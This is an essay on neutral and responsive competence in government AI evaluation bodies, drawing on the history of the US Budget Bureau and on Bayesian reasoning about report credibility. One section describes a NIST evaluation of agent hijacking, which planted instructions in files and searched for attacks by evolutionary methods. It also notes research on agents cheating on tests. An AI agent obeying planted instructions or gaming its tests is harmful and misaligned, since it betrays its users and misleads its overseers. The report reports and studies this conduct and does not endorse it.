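# Neutral and responsive competence in government AI evaluation bodies

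## What neutral and responsive competence mean, and what an AI evaluation body does

Neutral competence and responsive competence are two standards by which political scientists judge a government's expert staff. Officials with neutral competence apply the same standards to their expert work, and are equally candid, whichever leaders hold office. Officials with responsive competence use their expertise to serve the goals and political needs of the current leader. American scholars developed both ideas while studying the civil service and the presidency, decades before any government tested an AI model.

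The distinction now matters for a small group of government units, called evaluation bodies here, that test AI models and report on their capabilities and safety. The United States and Britain each have one. They work mostly on frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. Their results can change minds only if scientists and companies outside government believe them. The presidents or ministers who fund the work may stop if they don't find it useful.

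### Where the two terms come from

The older term, neutral competence, goes back to the political scientist Herbert Kaufman. In *Emerging Conflicts in the Doctrines of Public Administration*, Kaufman (1956) argued that Americans had built their administrative institutions in pursuit of three values, one after another: representativeness, neutral competence and executive leadership. Representativeness meant control of administration by elected people, especially legislatures. Neutral competence was the aim of nineteenth-century civil service reformers, who wanted to end the spoils system, in which the winning party gave jobs, contracts and other favours to its supporters. Supporters of executive leadership complained that control of government was split among legislators, bureaucrats, party organisers and interest groups, and they wanted a president or governor strong enough to unify it. The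 three periods overlap, and Kaufman thought it impossible to date them precisely.

Kaufman (1956) defined neutral competence as the "ability to do the work of government expertly" and by "explicit, objective standards" rather than out of loyalty to a person or party. Overeem (2010), in *The politics-administration dichotomy*, pointed out that this definition combines two separate ideas, the absence of political involvement and professional skill. An official can be politically uninvolved without being skilled, or the reverse.

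Most of the reformers Kaufman described defended neutral competence as a way to achieve representativeness. They expected an orderly and skilled administration to give elected officers more control over policy than they could have under patronage. A few reformers did think experts should govern. Kaufman described them as a disillusioned group who had lost faith in the people's capacity to rule themselves and wanted an aristocracy of talent.

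In a 1975 article on the president's budget office, Hugh Heclo defined neutral competence as giving "cooperation and best independent judgment of the issues to partisan bosses" while remaining "sufficiently uncommitted" to do the same for their successors. The definition fits an adviser better than a clerk because it calls for independent judgment. Stuart Shapiro quoted it in a 2023 article for the Cato Institute and wrote that it largely became the accepted norm among scholars of public administration.

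Staff who cooperate with partisan bosses cannot also be independent of elected control. Heclo's staff work for politicians and help them carry out their decisions. They also owe those politicians their best judgment, so they cannot be indifferent or keep their doubts to themselves. Park and Han (2018), in *Bureaucratic Responses to the Cross Pressures of Political Neutrality*, listed four things an official can do on receiving an order that seems professionally wrong: resign, object, drag their feet, or carry it out faithfully. Heclo's definition fits an official who objects and then, if the leader insists, complies or leaves. It excludes foot-dragging, because an official who quietly works slowly withholds both cooperation and judgment. President Truman described the leader's role to his budget staff, as one of them recalled: "Give me your best professional analysis, I'll make the political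 judgement." Pfiffner, in *OMB*, a history of that budget office, used the remark to show how career analysis and political judgment once reached a president separately.

Terry Moe supplied the rival term, responsive competence, in a 1985 essay, *The Politicized Presidency*. In the wording that Park and Han quote, it is competence willingly put at the president's disposal and "developed and adapted in light of his political needs." It still requires skill, so a flatterer who knows nothing does not have it. Heclo's adviser would give the next president the same analysis, while the staff Moe described shape their expertise around the president they have. Moe argued that modern presidents have little choice but to seek such staff.

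Responsiveness has a serious democratic justification. Voters choose leaders partly to change things, and they do not choose the experts. Many policy decisions depend on values as well as facts, and Shapiro, who admires neutral analysts, accepted that elected officials should settle conflicts of value. The political scientist Francis Rourke observed that politicians also suspect officials of bias, or even sabotage, and that neutral competence has been most acceptable to presidents with modest ambitions for change. A new government that wants to reverse its predecessor's AI policy has some reason to question whether the people its predecessor hired are neutral.

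### The vocabulary of control

Both definitions assume that one party gives direction and another has the knowledge. Political scientists call the directing party the principal, meaning the person or body an agency answers to, such as a president, minister or legislature. An agency can have several principals. An American agency, for example, takes direction from the president and money from Congress, and the two may want different things from it.

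A principal who distrusts an agency can respond with politicization, which means filling the agency's posts with people chosen because they agree with the principal or are loyal to the principal. Pfiffner noted that critics use the word more broadly, to include an agency serving the president's personal political interests at the expense of the lasting interests of the presidency. The other common response is centralization, which means moving decisions from agencies into the leader's own office.

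Insulation means rules that limit what a principal can do to an agency's staff, methods, money or publications. It is usually partial, and can protect an agency's reports without protecting the staff who write them. Economists at the Economic Research Service, a research office in the US Department of Agriculture, understood that politicians might not interfere with the content of their reports. But the first Trump administration moved the office's headquarters to Kansas City, which Shapiro could only interpret as an attempt to overhaul its personnel.

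### Four members of staff

Neutral and responsive competence are not simple opposites. For example, a minister might need her evaluation body to tell her by Friday whether a new open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) could help an unskilled criminal break into hospital computers.

Ruth knows the field. She runs the same test she would run for any government and reports on Friday that the model helps a little, adding that she had time to try only two kinds of network. Martin is just as skilled. He knows that the minister is choosing between warning hospitals and making a demand of the developer, so he designs his test around that choice and tells her which results her opponents will use against her. Colin came from the minister's election campaign and would do anything for her, but he cannot tell a good test from a bad one, and his Friday memo is reassuring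 but wrong. Edith has no politics and writes a careful paper on measuring hacking ability in general, but it arrives in March, long after the minister has decided.

Ruth and Martin could well report the same number. Martin's work becomes dangerous only if he designs the test so that it cannot produce an unwelcome answer. Ruth was responsive in the everyday sense, since she answered the question on time, and doing so did not make her less neutral. Edith could also have answered on time and remained neutral.

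Colin lets the minister down most badly, and real agencies have had officials like him. Lewis's *Revisiting the Administrative Presidency* cites the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which employed two to three times as many political appointees as other agencies of its size. Outside evaluations traced administrative problems to this structure, which left the agency less competent, unresponsive and eventually harder for the president to control. Loyalty did not produce responsive competence because the agency lacked the necessary competence.

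Surveys suggest that ability and responsiveness often go together in career officials. Edwards (2001), in *Why Not the Best?*, reported that 83% of appointees from the Reagan, Bush and Clinton administrations called the career staff competent, and 81% called them responsive. These are the impressions of political bosses, who may have taken "responsive" to mean only willing, a weaker sense than Moe's. Wolf (1999), in *Neutral and Responsive Competence*, argued that a whole agency, the US Bureau of the Budget, had both competences at once in the 1940s.

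### One test in five stages

An evaluation has five stages: choosing the question, choosing the method, reaching the finding, releasing it, and using it in a decision. A leader's wishes can properly influence some of these stages but are harmful at others. One example is the US centre's work on "agent hijacking", which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026), part of the US Commerce Department, described in a March briefing. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by operating software, for instance by reading email and editing files.

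**The question** was whether an attacker could take over such an agent by planting instructions in the material it reads. A leader may legitimately pick questions, because staff and computers are scarce and deciding which danger deserves them is a matter of priorities. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 asked for evaluations of frontier models from China, including how closely their answers follow Communist Party talking points. Another government might ask about something else. The risk at this stage is that a leader will leave out questions whose answers might be unwelcome. The reports could then mislead as a group even if each one is accurate.

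Staff built an imitation of Google's office software and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. They also wrote a program that looks for attacks by evolutionary search, which generates many variants, keeps the most successful and varies those again. They then measured how much searching it took to find an attack that worked on each model. NIST chose this approach on the grounds that security benchmarks often make models look more secure than they are against an attacker who adapts.

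A leader who preferred the flattering figure could therefore get it without falsifying anything, by ordering the easier benchmark. Leaders can set budgets, deadlines and levels of secrecy, but the choice of measure should not depend on who will like the result. That choice can't be wholly technical, though. According to Overeem, the administrative scholar Luther Gulick argued in 1933 that any official with discretion ends up making policy, and someone who decides which attacks count as realistic has plenty of discretion. Kaufman's "explicit, objective standards" are a partial answer, since outsiders can inspect and dispute them. The US centre has issued draft guidelines of this kind on keeping automated evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible, with public comments open until the end of March 2026.

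The program found strong attacks against leading models, and found that Chinese models were more vulnerable than American ones. A leader's wishes should not influence findings like these. Staff already have trouble establishing what is true. The centre has also published research on how AI agents cheat on standard tests to score higher, so someone has to judge whether a score is genuine. Someone could distort a finding without reporting a false number, for example by removing the margin of error.

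**Release** of results is harder to judge. The centre published its first hijacking experiments in a technical blog post in January 2025 and shared its improved code with other evaluators. It shares other results more narrowly. Its agreements with developers provide for confidential sharing so that the companies can improve their safeguards, and it sends national security findings to partner agencies. Protecting trade secrets or keeping a working attack from spreading is a good reason to withhold results, but sparing the government embarrassment is not. Outsiders can't tell which reason lies behind a decision not to publish, which is a reason to set the publication rules before anyone knows the results.

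The leader decides how to **use** the findings. An agency head who reads that agents are easy to hijack may ban them, buy them with extra safeguards, or accept the risk. The economists Shapiro interviewed at the Economic Research Service and the Congressional Budget Office set out alternatives without recommending one, and accepted that politicians might ignore the report. A leader oversteps only by telling the public that the staff found something they did not.

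Five audiences need different things from this process. Scientists need enough detail about the method to repeat the test or find its mistakes. Developers want to learn the details of a weakness early and in private, before attackers do, and want some assurance that their rivals face the same test. Leaders need an answer, including any bad news, before they have to decide. Legislators, who approve funding and write laws, need an account that the executive has not filtered. Most members of the public will never read a technical report, so they need a plain statement of the risk and a reason to trust whoever makes it.

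These needs conflict when an evaluation body releases its findings. Sharing them confidentially suits a developer but leaves scientists with nothing to check. Publishing the code and method but withholding the dangerous details is a compromise that helps scientists more than it helps a legislator who wants to know which product failed.

### The American and British bodies

The US centre began as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The 2025 reform left it inside NIST, and so under the Secretary of Commerce. It had no statutory basis when a House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to give it one, according to Roll Call's *Federal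 AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out the centre's duties on 3 June 2025, in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). The centre was to be industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI systems, and its staff were to:

- develop security guidelines and help industry to write voluntary standards;
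- make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons;
- assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition;
- look for security flaws, backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems;
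- coordinate evaluations with other agencies, including the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence community;
- represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" and work for American dominance of international AI standards.

Most of these are priorities that an elected government is entitled to choose. The last is harder to reconcile with the rest, because it gives an office that measures American AI the job of promoting American interests in AI as well. When such an office reports that American models are safer than Chinese ones, it may be right, but a sceptical reader in a third country has a reason to discount the report before reading it. The centre's agreements with developers are also voluntary. Under them, developers can give the centre access to models before and after release and waive their terms of service so that testers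 may try to break the safeguards. A developer that lost confidence in the centre could decline to renew that access.

UK AISI is Britain's AI Security Institute, known until February 2025 as the AI Safety Institute. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its principal is the minister who heads that department. No Act of Parliament created it. NIST lists it among the US centre's partners.

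This report judges such bodies by their credibility and durability. Credibility is how far a body's reports change the beliefs of informed people who do not share the principal's interests. Durability means keeping staff, functions and published output through changes of principal, not just keeping an office open. A new name is weak evidence for or against durability. The US centre published its first hijacking experiments in the month that Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden, and NIST was still presenting that line of work as current in March 2026, so at least one function outlasted a change of president. But by November 2026 the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

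## The US Bureau of the Budget, the case behind the distinction

Heclo, Moe and Wolf all argued from the history of the Bureau of the Budget, a small agency that Congress created in 1921 to assemble a single annual budget for the executive branch. For almost two decades it was part of the Treasury Department. Its first director, Charles Dawes, insisted that it had nothing to do with policy. He joked that if Congress passed a law putting garbage on the White House steps, the Bureau's "regrettable duty" would be to advise on how to spread the most garbage at the least cost. Pfiffner noticed that career staff still told this story in the 1980s, but the Bureau's principal had since changed from Congress to the president, and in their version the president gave the order.

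### Career staff under Roosevelt and Truman

In 1939, Franklin Roosevelt moved the Bureau into the new Executive Office of the President, a group of agencies that work directly for the president. Two years earlier, a committee led by Louis Brownlow had advised that "the president needs help". According to the Niskanen Center's *Recombining government*, scholars of public administration welcomed the reforms as creating the neutral, expert bureaucracy they had long wanted, accountable to a president who would carry out the public's will. They did not expect neutral expertise to conflict with accountability to the president.

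Roosevelt was a Democrat, and his budget director, Harold Smith, was a registered Republican, as Rudalevige points out in *'The instruments with which to work'*. Smith's staff grew from 45 people in 1939 to about 600 in 1945. All but the director and sometimes the deputy were career officials. Most of their power came from examining the departments' budget requests year after year, until they knew where each department padded its requests. A separate division of more than a hundred people set up new wartime agencies and fixed failing ones.

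The Bureau also ran "central clearance". A department that wanted Congress to pass a law had to send its proposal to the Bureau first, and Bureau staff decided whether it agreed with the president's programme. Career officials made most of these decisions, in regular contact with White House aides. Roger Jones headed the work from 1949 to 1957, first under Truman, a Democrat, and then under Eisenhower, a Republican. His job was political in the sense that he had to know what each president wanted and judge bills against it. His service to presidents of both parties is close to what Heclo meant by neutral competence.

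Roosevelt wanted more than obedience from the Bureau's staff. The political scientist Richard Neustadt, whom Pfiffner quotes, wrote that Roosevelt wanted "cool, detached appraisals" of the departments' plans and of the bright ideas that he and his friends came up with. James Rowe, one of Roosevelt's personal aides, said his own job was to look after the president and the Bureau's was to protect the interests of the presidency. Under Truman the Bureau moved somewhat closer to daily politics. James Webb, its director from 1946 to 1949, involved it more in relations with Congress and in developing new programmes.

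### How the Bureau became the Office of Management and Budget

By the 1960s presidents were complaining about the Bureau. Kennedy and Johnson wanted large new social programmes, and neither thought it had the creative energy to design them. Johnson spent much of a year pressing the budget director for five of his best men to find out what the agencies were about to do. William Carey, an assistant director at the time, recalled that the Bureau never came close to satisfying Johnson.

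Many of the career staff thought the presidents had a point. In a 1959 self-evaluation, they strongly supported placing political appointees lower down in the Bureau. In a 1967 paper for another internal study, staff complained that the Bureau was "almost completely without people who have political sensitivity". Pfiffner found it ironic that Bureau veterans later deplored a politicization that career professionals had partly begun.

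Richard Nixon went much further in 1970. He turned the Bureau into the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and put new political appointees, called program associate directors, in charge of the divisions where career staff examined budgets. Lewis (2005), in *Staffing Alone*, counted four of these appointees at the start. OMB's director, George Shultz, took an office in the West Wing near Nixon's and worked mainly as a presidential adviser.

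Appointees remained few, at about a tenth of OMB's staff even in recent years, according to Rudalevige. But the new directors stood between the budget examiners and the president, so they could influence far more of the office's work than their number suggests. They could now add political judgement to the career analysis before it reached the White House, and the president might not see where the analysis ended and the judgement began.

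### What Heclo thought it cost

Heclo wrote his 1975 article soon after these changes. In Lewis's summary, he argued that they had made OMB less impartial and hampered communication, and that they threatened its continuity, its institutional memory, cooperation between its units and its work as a broker. He thought this harmed both the agency and the presidency.

Brokering is perhaps the least obvious loss. Suppose the Labor and Treasury departments disagree about the cost of a new pension. A budget office can settle the dispute easily if both departments believe it would have produced the same estimate if their positions were reversed. If they suspect it started from the answer the White House preferred, each has a reason to withhold information and take the quarrel to the president. Communication suffers in a similar way, because people tell less to an office that may use what they say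 against them.

Turnover weakens continuity and institutional memory. A career official complained that most program associate directors left within two years and were impatient with the history of an issue. Someone who doesn't know that a scheme failed ten years ago may well propose it again, and an examiner who does know must persuade a supervisor who has just arrived.

Much of this evidence is testimony from officials, who did not all agree. Dale McOmber, who had run OMB's budget review, thought the office's new role called for more political sensitivity at lower levels. James McIntyre, Jimmy Carter's budget director, wanted more appointees. Nixon's reorganisation also coincided with other pressures. Pfiffner (2022), in *OMB, the Presidency, and the Federal Budget*, attributed part of the later change in budgeting to partisan polarization and the growing attention to deficits, so appointees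 cannot account for everything critics disliked about the office by the 1980s.

### Moe's argument for responsive competence

Nathan (1976) opened *The "Administrative Presidency"* with a story about Kennedy, who reportedly told a caller, "I agree with you," and added that he didn't know if the government would. The remark describes the problem that Moe set out to explain nine years later.

Moe began by observing that voters hold a president responsible for the whole government's performance, including parts the president barely controls. A president's re-election, standing among opinion leaders and place in history all depend on appearing to lead the government successfully. But the American constitution divides power, and a president has few formal means of meeting voters' expectations, which, Moe wrote, "far outstrip the institutional capacity of presidents to perform."

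Presidents in this position would like to redesign the government to suit themselves, but they mostly can't, because Congress resists, agencies have their own defenders, and a term lasts four years. They therefore work with what they can control. They can enlarge the White House staff, whose members they choose and can dismiss, and they can appoint people to agencies far from the White House. Moe also expected them to seek more posts for appointees by "manipulating civil service rules, proposing minor reorganizations, and pressing for modifying legislation". Centralization and politicization were thus the easiest tools available, and he expected presidents of either party to use them, whatever their character.

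Presidents might do this knowing that expertise would suffer. In Moe's account, a president is mainly a politician and cares more about whether an organisation responds to political needs than about how effective it is. A slightly worse analysis, delivered in time by someone who understands those needs, can be more useful to the president than an excellent one from someone who doesn't. Moe called the choice rational because it follows from the president's incentives, which doesn't mean that the country gains from it.

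Critics had said that politicization and centralization undermine established institutions, prevent new sources of support from growing, and give decisions to the people least able to make them. *Moe: The Politicized Presidency* (2010), an online outline of Moe's essay, lists these objections. Moe answered that the critics had considered only these harms, because they judged presidents by how well they protected neutral competence. Wikisum's *Moe. 1985. The politicized presidency*, a set of graduate-student notes, gives his conclusion that scholars must also consider the consequences of a neutral bureaucracy, "namely, a weak president". If officials can outlast or ignore a president elected to change things, elections change less, and voters still blame the president.

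This is a serious answer to Heclo, though only a partial one. The losses Heclo described fall on the presidency as well as on the civil service, and some appear after the president who caused them has left. Moe's theory explains why a president would discount them. Joel Aberbach and Bert Rockman, two political scientists who studied senior officials for decades, took a middle position in 1988. They accepted politicization and centralization as proper presidential responses "to a degree". They thought the same tactics ruined governance and eventually hurt the president too if taken past a certain point, which they admitted nobody could specify.

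Moe's argument has held up well as a prediction. Near the end of the first Trump administration, officials planned to move OMB staff into Schedule F, a job category with little protection against dismissal. The next administration rescinded Schedule F. Shapiro, in *Threats to Administrative Competence*, warned that its return would take the country past any debate between neutral and responsive competence, towards the old spoils system. Rudalevige reported that in Trump's second term OMB's leaders hoped to make most of its staff effectively political appointees. In June 2026 Trump made close to 8,000 workers across the federal government easier to fire by reclassifying their positions (Bogardus 2026, *Trump strips civil service protections from thousands of workers*).

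### Wolf's return to the 1940s

Moe's argument depends on the factual premise that established expert agencies are not as responsive as presidents need them to be. His main example was the Bureau. He argued that its mission of economy and efficiency clashed with the plans of presidents who wanted expensive new programmes. Roosevelt and Truman put up with the Bureau because they had little choice, Kennedy and Johnson often bypassed it, and Nixon and Reagan captured it by placing partisans at the top. On this account, the Bureau had to either give up its neutral competence or fail the president.

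Wolf went back to the years from 1939 to 1948, when the theory should have been easy to confirm if it was right. He found that both presidents in those years kept giving the Bureau more to do, expanded its staff and authority, and regularly asked its professionals for advice on policy as well as administration. Wolf concluded that they relied on the Bureau because it served them well, and that its neutral competence did not appear to suffer.

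Wolf and Moe both regard the Bureau of that period as expert and nonpartisan, and presidents as rational people pursuing their own needs. They disagree about whether Roosevelt and Truman found the Bureau unresponsive, and therefore about whether an agency must give up one kind of competence to have the other. One clear case of an agency with both is enough to refute the claim that an agency must choose, but it can't show that the combination is common or that it would have survived Lyndon Johnson's presidency.

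Pfiffner's history contains an objection to Wolf. The White House staff of the 1940s was so small that presidents had to turn to the Bureau for help with their priorities, so "choice" sounds too strong. But by Moe's reasoning, a president can enlarge the White House staff. The Bureau also grew more than tenfold in six years under Roosevelt, and he seems unlikely to have allowed this if he had found its people useless.

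The period also suited the Bureau unusually well. The president was mobilising for war and needed people who could organise new agencies quickly, and the Bureau had a near monopoly on that skill. Twenty years later, Johnson wanted policy ideas and early political warnings, which budget examiners had never specialised in. The Bureau's staff could be both neutral and responsive while the president needed what they knew, but neutrality alone did not make them useful once presidential needs changed.

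### How responsive were other senior officials?

The Bureau may have been exceptional, since its staff worked directly for the president. Aberbach and Rockman looked at the civil service more widely in a 1994 article, *Civil Servants and Policymakers: Neutral or Responsive Competence?*, and in a book published in 2000. The book's opening chapter, *Reforming the Bureaucracy*, describes long face-to-face interviews with top career officials and political appointees in domestic agencies in 1970, 1986–87 and 1991–92. All three rounds took place under Republican presidents, who often suspected the career service of favouring Democratic programmes.

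Aberbach and Rockman's evidence suggested that career executives will carry out what elected leaders want, provided that the leaders agree among themselves and supply realistic policies and adequate support. On this view, much of what presidents call resistance is a dispute between the president and Congress, with officials caught in the middle. The Reagan administration had made "responsive competence" fashionable, but they observed that the term meant responsiveness to the White House alone. An official who followed a law the president disliked could look disloyal while being responsive to Congress.

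Most officials appointed by the first President Bush said that senior civil servants worked hard to carry out the administration's policies, according to a survey by Aberbach and Rockman that Edwards reports. They also rated the civil servants as better managers than themselves. However, Bush had followed a president of his own party and was asking for less change. One of his appointees said that the administration wanted stability and competence in 1989, while in 1981 "we said, hey, let's make changes". Civil servants probably find it easier to respond to a request for stability and competence than to one for change.

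There was some resistance under Reagan. His administration tried to weaken enforcement at the Environmental Protection Agency, but the agency's staff kept up their inspections and even carried out more of them, according to research by Dan Wood and Richard Waterman. Heclo himself concluded in 1977 that sabotage by officials was common, though Edwards noted that Heclo offered no systematic evidence. But Edwards also listed eleven agencies, from the Food and Drug Administration to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where studies had found policy shifting in the president's direction.

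Part of that responsiveness may result from political control. Lewis cites Aberbach and Rockman's earlier finding that top managers, including career officials, were more Republican and more conservative in 1986–87 than in 1970. A president who changes who gets promoted will later have a more agreeable career staff. The interviews still weaken Moe's premise. If most senior officials respond to clear direction, a president gains less from replacing them than Moe supposes.

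### A private adviser and a public tester

The presidential incentives Moe described apply readily to AI evaluation. Voters would blame a president for an AI disaster even if the White House could not have prevented it, and the president can change the leadership of a testing office far more easily than the behaviour of an AI company. The argument fits Britain less well. Moe traced the problem to divided power, and Aberbach and Rockman pointed out that officials in a parliamentary system have, at least in theory, one principal. A British minister therefore has less reason to bypass those officials.

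The larger difference is who has to believe the work. If a budget examiner told Truman that a dam would cost twice the official estimate, only Truman needed to be convinced, and he could judge the examiner by past advice. But doctors, foreign governments and rival developers all have to decide whether to rely on an evaluation body's report that a model is safe to use in hospitals, and they can't call in the tester and ask what she really thinks. If they suspect that staff shaped the result to suit a president, the report becomes useless to them and much less useful to the president. A leader therefore has a selfish reason to leave findings alone, but only if he wants to persuade informed outsiders rather than just get a good headline.

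OMB's history shows the risk an advisory office takes when it begins to address the public. Heclo described OMB's shift as a move from "wholesaling advice to the Presidency" to "retailing policy to outsiders". OMB defended successive presidents' budgets with forecasts that the deficit would soon disappear, and the forecasts were repeatedly wrong. In the Reagan years, both appointees and career staff wrote newspaper articles supporting the president's budget, and career staff prepared more than fifty papers on wasteful spending by Congress. Philip Hughes, who had run central clearance before 1965, said that OMB's reputation for neutral expertise had been damaged since 1970.

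Some of that damage came from advocacy rather than poor analysis. OMB defended Nixon's refusal to spend money that Congress had approved, a policy that courts repeatedly ruled against. An evaluation body whose staff had to campaign for the government's AI policy could lose trust in the same way, even if all its test results were accurate.

Privacy probably made the Bureau's two kinds of competence easier to combine. Roosevelt could ask for a dispassionate appraisal of his own idea and then drop it without embarrassment. A minister whose testers publish an unwelcome result has to answer for it in public, so the same candour does more political damage. Wolf's case is encouraging, but the Bureau worked under easier conditions than an evaluation body does.

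The Bureau also had no supporters in Congress or among interest groups, so in Heclo's view it could only "be of use to the President of the day" or waste away. An evaluation body can acquire outside supporters, such as scientists who use its methods and companies that want a trusted test, and they may defend it against a hostile leader. But the companies may also want something in return, and they can press for it where their cooperation is voluntary.

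The Bureau remains a close model for the confidential part of an evaluation body's work, such as the national security findings that the US centre sends to other agencies. The readers are again a small group of officials, who can weigh a tester's judgement against their own political aims as long as the two are kept separate until the report reaches them. An appointee who edits the technical report before they see it prevents that comparison, much as Nixon's program associate directors could when they were placed above the budget examiners.

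## How political control changes what an expert report is worth

A hospital director who reads a government report on an AI model can't tell whether an appointee changed the report before it came out. But if she has a rough idea of how often that happens, she can work out how far the report should change her mind. The calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability for revising a belief given new evidence.

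### What a pass is worth

Suppose that half of all new models are safe enough for hospitals. An evaluation body has a good but imperfect test, which 90% of safe models and 20% of unsafe models pass. Out of 200 models, 100 are safe and 100 are not, and the results look like this:

| | Safe models | Unsafe models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 90 | 20 | 110 |
| Fail | 10 | 80 | 90 |

Before she reads anything, the director gives each model a 50% chance of being safe. If the body reports all its results honestly, a model that passes is one of 110, and 90 of those are safe. Her belief should rise to 90 ÷ 110, or 82%. Written out as Bayes' rule, the sum is:

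(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 ÷ 0.55 = 0.82

A fail should lower her belief to 10 ÷ 90, or 11%.

Now suppose an official who wants good news reports half of all fails as passes, picking them at random. Of the 90 fails, 45 become passes, 5 for safe models and 40 for unsafe ones. The reported passes now cover 95 safe models and 60 unsafe ones, so a pass raises the director's belief that a model is safe only to 95 ÷ 155, or 61%, even though the testers did the same work as before. If the official turned every fail into a pass, all 200 models would pass and the director's belief would stay at 50%.

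This can defeat the official's purpose. If the hospital buys only models it thinks are at least 75% likely to be safe, it would buy a model with an honest pass but not one from the doctored list. The government then can't persuade the hospital to buy any model, including the 90 safe ones that passed fairly.

Suspicion makes even an honest body's reports less useful, because the director has to rely on what she thinks happens inside it. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the body is honest and that someone turns half its fails into passes. She should then expect a quarter of the fails to become passes, and put the chance that a pass is correct at 92.5 ÷ 132.5, or about 70%. The hospital won't buy at that level, even if the body has changed nothing.

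### What silence is worth

Withholding a bad result is easier than changing it, and leaves no false statement for anyone to discover. Suppose the body publishes every pass and withholds every fail. A published pass is still worth 82%, because the body hasn't reported any fails as passes. But the director now has to interpret silence, and what she can infer from it depends on whether she knows a test took place.

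If she knows that the body tested the model but sees no result, she can conclude that the model failed. Her belief drops to 10 ÷ 90, or 11%, just as it would if the body had published the result, so the official gains nothing by withholding it.

The official does better if she doesn't know whether a model was tested. Say she thinks the body tests only half of all new models, chosen without regard to their safety. Of the 200 models, 100 go untested, 50 of them safe and 50 unsafe. Among the 100 tested, 45 safe and 10 unsafe models pass, and the body publishes those results. The other 5 safe and 40 unsafe models fail. In total, 55 safe and 90 unsafe models have no published result, so her belief that such a model is safe falls only to 55 ÷ 145, or 38%.

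Failed models now look the same as untested ones, so belief in both stands at 38%. This benefits the developers of failed models, since belief in their products should be 11%. It harms the developers of untested models, since belief in their products has fallen from 50%.

When a body announces tests in advance, officials can no longer easily hide a failure by staying silent, because silence after an announced test is evidence that the model failed. The announcement has to name the model and give a date for the result, or officials can always say that the test is unfinished. It also works only if the body reliably publishes passes. Suppose the body announces every test but keeps half its passes secret for good reasons, such as protecting a developer's trade secrets. The models without a published result then include 45 safe and 10 unsafe models that passed, and 10 safe and 80 unsafe models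 that failed. The totals are again 55 safe and 90 unsafe, so the director's estimate that such a model is safe returns to 38%. A body can often avoid this by publishing the verdict and withholding only the details. If it stops publishing altogether, as the US centre did in 2026, the director can learn nothing about any model from the lack of a published result.

Readers also have to guess which results a government would rather hide. *Expertise replaced*, an undated analysis from the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that works to strengthen the federal civil service, described appointees at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention withholding studies on bird flu and the COVID-19 vaccine from the agency's weekly journal. It also reported that the Food and Drug Administration directed its scientists to withdraw peer-reviewed studies that had found no significant safety concerns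 with COVID-19 and shingles vaccines. Because those findings were reassuring, a reader who assumed that governments suppress only bad news about a product would have drawn the wrong conclusion from their absence.

### Why leaders prefer experts who agree with them

Political scientists usually find that leaders delegate more to experts who share their aims than to independent ones, even though doctored reports persuade so poorly. They call this the ally principle. *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (Lewis 2007) summarises research finding that when legislatures disagree with an agency, they generally write more specific laws, tighten its procedures and monitor it more closely.

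The reasoning is sound when the leader only needs a good decision. For example, a minister might have to decide how long hospitals should wait before using a new model. The right wait is 2 weeks for simple models and 22 weeks for complicated ones, the two kinds are equally common, and she can't tell them apart. Without help she picks 12 weeks and is wrong by 10 weeks every time. An expert can tell them apart but is slightly more cautious, and would choose 5 weeks or 25. If she lets him decide, the wait is only 3 weeks longer than she wants. But an expert who wanted an extra 12 weeks in every case would leave her worse off than guessing. The closer the expert's aims are to hers, the more of the decision she can safely hand over.

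The principle works less well when the expert has to persuade a third party. The hospital director has no reason to value the expert's agreement with the minister. She is likely to suspect an ally of the minister of reporting fails as passes, which makes his passes worth 61% in the earlier example.

A tester who dislikes the minister's policy might instead report half of all passes as fails. He would then pass 45 safe models and 10 unsafe ones, so a model he passes still has an 82% chance (45 ÷ 55) of being safe. His fails are weaker evidence, because some of them are really passes. In general, a finding keeps its full value as evidence when it goes against the bias the reader suspects. A minister who wants to convince hospitals that a model is safe would therefore do better with a tester who opposes his policy than with a loyal one, and best with a neutral one, whose passes and fails both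 keep their full value.

If the same people also advise the minister in private, where an ally would suit her better, she has to choose.

### Why staff bother to become experts

Independent testers are of little use unless they are skilled, and skill takes effort to acquire. In *Slackers and Zealots*, Gailmard and Patty (2007) asked why anyone in government would master a difficult subject when the knowledge is worth much less to other employers. They used a mathematical model of a legislature and an official over two periods. The official may be a "zealot", who cares about what policy achieves, or a "slacker", who cares only about pay, and the legislature can't tell which. In each period, the legislature decides how much discretion to give the official. The official decides whether to make the effort to become an expert, and later whether to stay or take a better-paid job elsewhere.

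Slackers never become experts. Learning is hard work, it doesn't raise their pay, and they plan to leave anyway. A zealot has more to weigh up. In a simplified form of the model's condition, she learns only if

G + p × (I − L) > c

Here c is the cost of learning, and G is the value to her of making better-informed decisions straight away. p is the chance that she can keep her job if she wants it. I is her policy gain from staying on as an expert with more discretion rather than leaving the work to a successor, and L is the pay she gives up by staying. Gailmard and Patty assume that G is smaller than c, so nobody finds learning worthwhile for a short stay.

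Suppose c is 10, G is 6, I is 12 and L is 4. If she has a 90% chance of keeping her job, the left side is 6 + 0.9 × 8, or 13.2, which is more than c, so she learns. If the chance is 40%, the left side is 9.2 and she doesn't. If her job is perfectly safe but she loses most of her discretion, I falls to 3. That is less than L, so she plans to leave, and the left side falls to 6, which is too little to make learning worthwhile. She therefore needs both job security and some influence over policy.

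In this model, only officials who care about policy become experts, so a legislature never gets neutral competence in the old sense of expertise from people indifferent to the outcome. Gailmard and Patty call the result "politicized competence", meaning that the experts have policy views of their own. The one exception they allow is when officials and legislators want the same thing. Officials then learn the subject and do what the legislators would have done, but Gailmard and Patty consider such complete agreement rare.

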